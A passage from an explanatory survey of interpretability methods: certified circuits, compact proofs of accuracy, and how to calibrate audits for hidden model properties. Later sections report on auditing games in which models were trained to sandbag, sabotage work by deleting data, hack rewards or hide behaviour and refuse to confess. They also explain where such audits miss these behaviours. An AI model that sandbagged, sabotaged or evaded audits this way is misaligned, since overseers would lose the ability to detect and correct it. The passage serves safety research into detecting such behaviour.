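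3. Include a component if a statistical test shows that it appears in more than a share τ of such runs. Exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise, abstain, which leaves it out of the circuit without certifying that it doesn't belong.

An edit to the dataset adds, removes or replaces one example. A run deletes all r edited examples with probability pʳ, in which case the edits can't affect it. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ before the edits, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the values used for images, this guarantee covers one edit.

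The paper's main theorem states that the certified decision stays the same after an edit, but the proof in its appendix shows only that the majority vote does. A component that appears in 96% of runs might appear in only 56% after one edit, which is still a majority, but the method would then abstain.

For GPT-2 small, the certificates cover 8 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. Certifying 59 edits requires deleting 99% of the prompts, which leaves one per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. If an edge passes this test, the search reports it almost regardless of the prompts.

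The extra computing time can be small. On an image classifier, 1,000 separate searches took about 17 minutes, but saving and reusing each image's scores reduced this to 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single search. This shortcut works only for searches that score each example separately. ACDC doesn't, so it would have to run 1,000 times.

Certified circuits were also smaller. On GPT-2's IOI task, they matched the best accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges. On images, they were more accurate too, but that isn't evidence that they describe the network. Anani and colleagues test a circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits did not reproduce the network's behaviour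 there.

Stability also does not correct the search's errors. If EAP misses an important edge on every prompt because attention is saturated, the method will certify that the edge is outside the circuit.

### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Verifying a circuit doesn't require anyone to understand it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure understanding. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. The explanation scores well if the proven accuracy is close to the true accuracy and the proof is short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can apply this test to causal explanations found by any other method.

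Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it and copies what it attends to. Their proofs assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value.

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
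|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check a few types of sequence | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but bound related terms separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how ignoring the relationship between terms loosens a bound. Suppose one term is 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, and a second term is 0 when that number is odd and 10 when it is even. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0.

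The proofs also reflected how well the explanation fitted each network. Part of the explanation is that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. For proofs of similar length, the proven accuracy was generally higher in networks where this was closer to true.

### The dispute over group multiplication

The most interesting use of compact proofs has been in a dispute over what small networks learn when they combine rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form a mathematical group called S₅. The network receives two of them and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both, an operation called multiplication.

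In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. It scores each possible answer by multiplying this product by the matrix for the reverse of that answer, then adding up the diagonal of the result. For the main type of matrix they found, this score is one less than the number of objects left in their original places. The reverse of the correct answer returns all five objects to their original places, so the correct answer scores 4. Any other answer leaves at most three objects in place and scores at most 2.

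Their evidence was substantial. This pattern and one simpler one explained 84.8% of the variance in their main network's outputs, and ablating the parts their algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance. But they did not explain how the network's ReLU units multiply matrices.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) proposed a different algorithm based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects form five blocks of 24, grouped by where they send the first object. In this account, a neuron's input weights are nearly constant within each block. Its two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement sends a certain object to a certain place. Otherwise the neuron can activate, and its activation favours answers that send the object elsewhere.

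In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain how the neurons work together. In the main pattern, the neurons' weights come from five evenly spaced vectors, and each rearrangement of the objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. A full set of neurons covers all 25 pairs of vectors. If a network followed this description exactly, checking one pair of inputs would be enough to verify all 14,400 pairs.

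This also explains why networks learn this type of matrix more often than another of the same size. The common type needs 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least 100.

To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues build an ideal network that follows it exactly and calculate how far the correct answer leads in that network. They then bound how much the real network's differences from the ideal one could reduce that lead. If the correct answer leads by 10 and the differences can reduce the lead by at most 8, the real network must also give the correct answer. The proven accuracy is the share of input pairs that pass this test.

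They trained 100 networks on S₅. Testing every pair of inputs showed an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.2 seconds per network. Using their own account of how the networks work, they proved a lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds. Using the coset account, they could prove only a bound of 0% for every network.

Although the average was 50.4%, the account proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half. Inspection showed that many of the failed networks did not fit the account, because some of the 25 pairs were missing or a value that the neurons should share varied between them. In the 55 networks without these faults, the average proven accuracy was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so checking for those properties would not have revealed these differences.

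The bounds show that the new account explains about half the networks well. They do not show that the coset account is false, and the coset account's observations about individual neurons follow from the new account. Wu and colleagues had to turn the coset account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They report no separate bound for the matrix account but say they could not get a useful one from either earlier account.

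The dispute also exposed a weakness in ablation and similar interventions. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by intervening on networks, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated the interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm. A tight bound is therefore better evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention is, though a failed proof is only weak evidence against the explanation.

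### Larger networks and other circuits

None of these proofs of faithfulness or accuracy covers a language model. The largest network that Hadad and colleagues tested has 72 filters, and the compact proofs are for networks with a single layer of attention or hidden units. *Certified Circuits* can cover GPT-2 small because it certifies that the search's results are stable, which does not require proving anything about the network's computation.

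Compact proofs are hard to extend because small unexplained errors accumulate. A thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless it can rule out the case where they all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues found that bounding the error in each matrix separately gave a total orders of magnitude larger than the true error. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones. The results would be tighter but no longer cover every input, a serious drawback for an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

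Researchers are trying other ways to extend these proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) derives compact proofs from a crosscoder, which suits proofs better than an SAE trained on one layer because its features span several layers of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves narrower statements about a transformer, for example that an attention head gives its highest score to the same token for every input in a small region.

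Even if a circuit provably gives the correct output for every input, other circuits may do so too. In the XOR network, v₁ alone does this, and so do v₂ and v₄ together, although the two circuits compute the output differently.

A proof of high accuracy also doesn't cover every input. In the task with four numbers, the network could output anything on almost 800,000 sequences and still meet a proven accuracy of 95.3%.

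Proving that a circuit is sufficient does not rule out other behaviour. In the earlier network, x + 10 × ReLU(x − 0.9), the x term matches the full output exactly for inputs between 0 and 0.8. A proof that the x term is sufficient on that range is valid, but the ReLU unit still changes the output above 0.9. To prove that a behaviour is absent, a researcher has to define the forbidden output and prove that no input in a chosen region produces it. This proof doesn't need a circuit, but it covers only that region and works only for networks the verifier can handle.

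## Turning search results into an audit claim

An interpretability audit tests whether a model has a specified hidden property, such as a secret loyalty or a tendency to deliberately do badly on safety tests. Existing proofs cover only small networks, so auditors of language models must rely on searches that can miss the property. If a search finds nothing, the property may be absent or the search may have missed it. The result is informative only if the auditor knows how often the same audit misses the property in models that have it.

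### Calibrating an audit

As in the tests on artificial features, auditors can measure this miss rate only on cases that someone has planted:

1. Define the property and decide in advance what evidence will count as finding it.
2. Train the property into a set of test models, using several training methods, and check that each model really has it.
3. Prepare clean models with similar training but without the property. They act as a null baseline for the whole audit.
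4. Give all the models to auditors who don't know which are which, with the same tools, time limit and decision rule as in the real audit.
5. Count the planted models they miss and the clean models they flag.
6. Run the same audit, unchanged, on the real model.

If the auditors improve their tools after seeing the answers, they need new test models to measure the improved version.

The calibration has to cover the whole audit because every stage can fail. If a dictionary contains a latent for the property in 60% of cases, and the auditor recognises its meaning in half of those, the audit detects only 30% of cases. Tests on artificial features measure only whether the dictionary contains the latent, and SAEs mostly missed the rare features even in those tests.

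### What the counts can show

The earlier calculation for retrained dictionaries also applies here. If auditors find all n planted cases, the miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence.

| Planted cases, all found | Miss rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for the 5% limit from 59 to 93. Small tests leave the detection rate very uncertain. If auditors find three of four planted cases, the best estimate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

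To work out what a clean result means, the auditor also needs the false alarm rate and a prior, which is the probability of the property before the audit. Suppose the prior is 10%, the audit detects 75% of real cases, and it wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |

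Of the 835 models with a clean result, 25 have the property, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model has it from 10% to about 3%. Of the 165 flagged models, 75 (45%) have the property, so a flag is a reason to investigate further but doesn't establish that the model has it.

These figures assume the 75% is exact. If it came from finding three of four cases, the probability after a clean result could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 9%, and 9% is barely below the 10% prior. The probability also depends on the prior, and with a prior of 50% the same clean result would leave it at 22%.

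All of this assumes that the planted cases resemble real ones. Suppose an audit finds 59 of 59 planted cases, but only half of real cases are similar to them and the audit misses all the others. The detection rate the test supports then falls from 95% to about 48%. Planting more cases of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a property in a model and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game in 2025 in which the property was a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a task. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), describes what appears to be the same game and reports that some teams used interpretability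 tools productively. But the success was not due to interpretability alone, because the game also introduced a technique in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message, and this needs no access to the model's internals.

The interval of 19% to 99% applies only to this one model. Repeating the game with more teams would show more precisely how often people find this objective, but not how often they would find a different one. The game also included no clean models, so it provides no false alarm rate.

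*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three benign models among its five. The other two sandbagged, meaning they concealed a capability during tests. They did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models could do better. The team that made the models could also add distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

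The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' activations. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but classified only two of the five models correctly, the same number they would have got right by flagging every model.

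In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. Two other models were benign. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does a similar job in the real audits then classified all five models correctly within a two-hour limit.

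| Game | Hidden property found | 95% interval for detection | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | By 3 of 4 teams | 19–99% | None included |
| Sandbagging, first phase | In 1 of 2 models | 1–99% | 3 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage | In 3 of 3 models | 29–100% | 0 of 2 |

The sabotage game also shows why calibration should cover the whole audit. Without the researcher, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs through its report and average scores. It almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but these summaries were easy to miss among thousands of others. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

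This game calibrates an audit of behaviour, since the auditor worked from transcripts rather than the models' activations. Treutlein and colleagues also limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. Their result doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that sabotages subtly, hides its intentions or recognises that it is being tested.

### Whether interpretability beats questioning the model

Automated auditors make it practical to test many models. One that Anthropic used for its Claude 4 models found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is 35% to 93%.

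AuditBench compares auditing tools on 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made these by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. They trained half the models on conversations that show the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalizes confessions. The auditor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the success rate with ordinary chat and with some of the extra tools.

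| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: the auditor adds a direction to the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

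The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. These figures are for versions in which another language model writes many varied prompts. Without those prompts, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received only the weaker training against confessing. On these, the five tools tested raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Honesty steering did the most harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

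SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped in one case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with an SAE and 15 with prefilling. The SAE's active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. In another case, an SAE showed latents for competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor did not work out what they meant.

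In the sandbagging game, by contrast, probes were much more effective than reading transcripts or trying prompts, because they indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. The results probably differ because the models in AuditBench display their behaviour when someone asks the right question. The sandbaggers that Taylor and colleagues describe had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked like honest failures. But the probes also raised false alarms on the distracting habits. The researchers tried SAEs only after they knew which models were sandbagging, so that test can't show whether SAEs would have helped in a blind audit.

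Another weakness of questioning is that the auditor has to think of the right situation. Kane, Jiao and colleagues avoid this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) by training a small part of a model on examples of the suspected behaviour. The model's response reveals whether it already had the behaviour, presumably because such a model needs less training to show it. The auditor has to name the behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The method worked on models with planted behaviours and on some with naturally occurring ones, but the researchers have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

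### Reading a benchmark's detection rate

An auditor's success rate on AuditBench can't be taken as its detection rate in a real audit. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the auditor would report one in a clean model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because someone auditing a real model would have to check all ten, and most or all of them would be wrong.

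Detection rates vary widely between behaviours, which the average does not show. With ordinary chat, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. When it could read transcripts from another automated auditor, the counts were 37 and 41. An audit for one property should therefore use the detection rate for that property.

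The 64 runs also covered only four models for each behaviour, so they amount to fewer than 64 independent planted cases. Similarly, 600 restarts from similar states amount to fewer than 600 independent starts. If runs were independent, five runs with a success rate of 35.5% each would find 89% of the hidden behaviours. In practice, repeated runs add little for a behaviour that the auditor almost never finds. If each run has a 10% chance of a false alarm, five independent runs would flag 41% of clean models.

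### How well planted models stand in for real ones

How a behaviour is planted can change the result as much as which tool is used. In AuditBench, averaging over tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar effect in models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors who saw only inputs and outputs found the bias more often in models that mentioned it more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A researcher could therefore get a high detection rate by planting properties in a way that makes models talk about them.

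Planted cases could be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model's representations, while a problem that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues note that training may restore performance more easily in a password-locked model than in one that sandbags to achieve its own goals. But they also trained their models to sandbag directly, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, and a real sandbagger that does plan in its written reasoning might be easier to catch.

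The best practical way to test an audit is to plant each property in several ways, report the detection rate for each, and highlight the lowest. Testing it on naturally occurring problems that researchers later confirmed would be better, but few such cases exist. Detection also has theoretical limits, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in certain models so that no practical test can detect it.

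### How Anthropic words its findings

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 cards use interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that certain reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. Because this is a claim that something is present, its reliability depends on the false alarm rate, which is how often the same analysis indicates awareness in a model that lacks it.

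Claims of absence depend on the search's miss rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. This wording is accurate because it describes the search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses stronger wording, that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Because this describes the model, a reader could easily take it to mean that no such properties exist.

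The September card also has a section on possible blind spots in the automated audit. Its analyses of the model's internals appear under the heading on how reliable the alignment assessment is, so Anthropic uses interpretability partly to check its behavioural evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown "unlikely" given the alignment assessment, and "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given other evidence, such as experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trained the new ones. Combining these arguments, it calls such misalignment "very unlikely" overall. This resembles the calculation with a prior, where the audit lowers a probability that was already fairly low. But the arguments strengthen one another only if they are at least partly independent. If the audits of earlier models had the same blind spots as the current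 one, experience with those models is weaker evidence than it seems.

Verbal grades are also hard to check. The summary of the June card first described alignment risk as "low", and Anthropic later corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. In September, the company raised its assessment for the new model from "very low" to "low", citing incidents of models misbehaving during cybersecurity tests. This was a reasonable response to new evidence, but without numbers a reader can't tell how much the assessment changed.

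*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), an outside critique, praises the card's openness about its limits but argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. One concern is that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model under test. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, much as repeated searches can agree because they share the same error in their objective.

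### Nanda and Amodei on dependable detection

Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually provide a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence of deception because a deceptive model will try to behave well. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and that Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

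Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to hold a similar view. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws but argues that interpretability has equally serious ones. Current tools make errors and miss things, and proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception is very hard. Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful as one of several safeguards. Later that year, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that Nanda now considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

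Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they appear to. Amodei hopes for a high probability of detection, not certainty, and wants to use the scan alongside other methods. Nanda objects to relying on interpretability for very high reliability, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. That standard is much higher than detecting "most" problems. To meet it without other methods, an audit would have to detect all of 2,995 planted cases, and every case would have to resemble the real threat.

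The value of combining safeguards depends on whether they miss the same cases. If an interpretability search and a behavioural test each detect 75% of cases and their misses are independent, together they miss about 6%. If both miss the same cases, they still miss 25%. Combining them also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of clean models and these errors are independent, 19% of clean models would get at least one false alarm.

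One commenter on Nanda's post argued that proving a negative might not require understanding everything. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where deception might hide. Another commenter answered that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the small parts of models that researchers had studied. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction could carry information that the SAE's labels do not describe, so even the part researchers think they understand might not be safe.

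Another reply is that experiments may overstate how well asking models about their goals would work on a real product. Companies train their products heavily to appear friendly, whereas researchers do much less to shape what their test models say. A product's internals could therefore be a more faithful source than its answers. Nanda agreed in principle. AuditBench partly tests this idea, because its stronger training against confession puts more pressure on what models say. That training made questioning less effective, which fits the reply, but interpretability tools did worse than ordinary chat on those models. This doesn't settle the question, because commercial training is far more extensive.

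### An example of an audit statement

"We found no evidence of sandbagging" leaves out almost everything a reader needs. A useful statement identifies the model and property, describes the search, reports the calibration and its error rates, and says which cases the result covers. Here is an example with invented figures:

> The audit team looked for signs that version 3.2 of the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on tests of biological knowledge. The team examined latents from three sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds, applied a sandbagging probe, questioned the model with 2,000 varied prompts and fine-tuned a copy on correct answers. No result met the criteria the team had set in advance. Before the audit, the team tested the same procedure on 60 models with planted sandbagging and 60 clean models, without knowing which were which. Other researchers had trained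 the planted models using six methods. The team missed 6 planted models (10%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 21%), no more than two from any one method, and wrongly flagged 3 clean models (5%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 14%). A reader who gave this kind of sandbagging a 10% probability before the audit should now give it about 1%, or about 2.4% if the true miss rate is at the top of its interval. These figures assume any real sandbagging resembles the planted cases. They do not cover other subjects, other hidden properties, later versions of the model or a model that someone has trained to defeat this audit.
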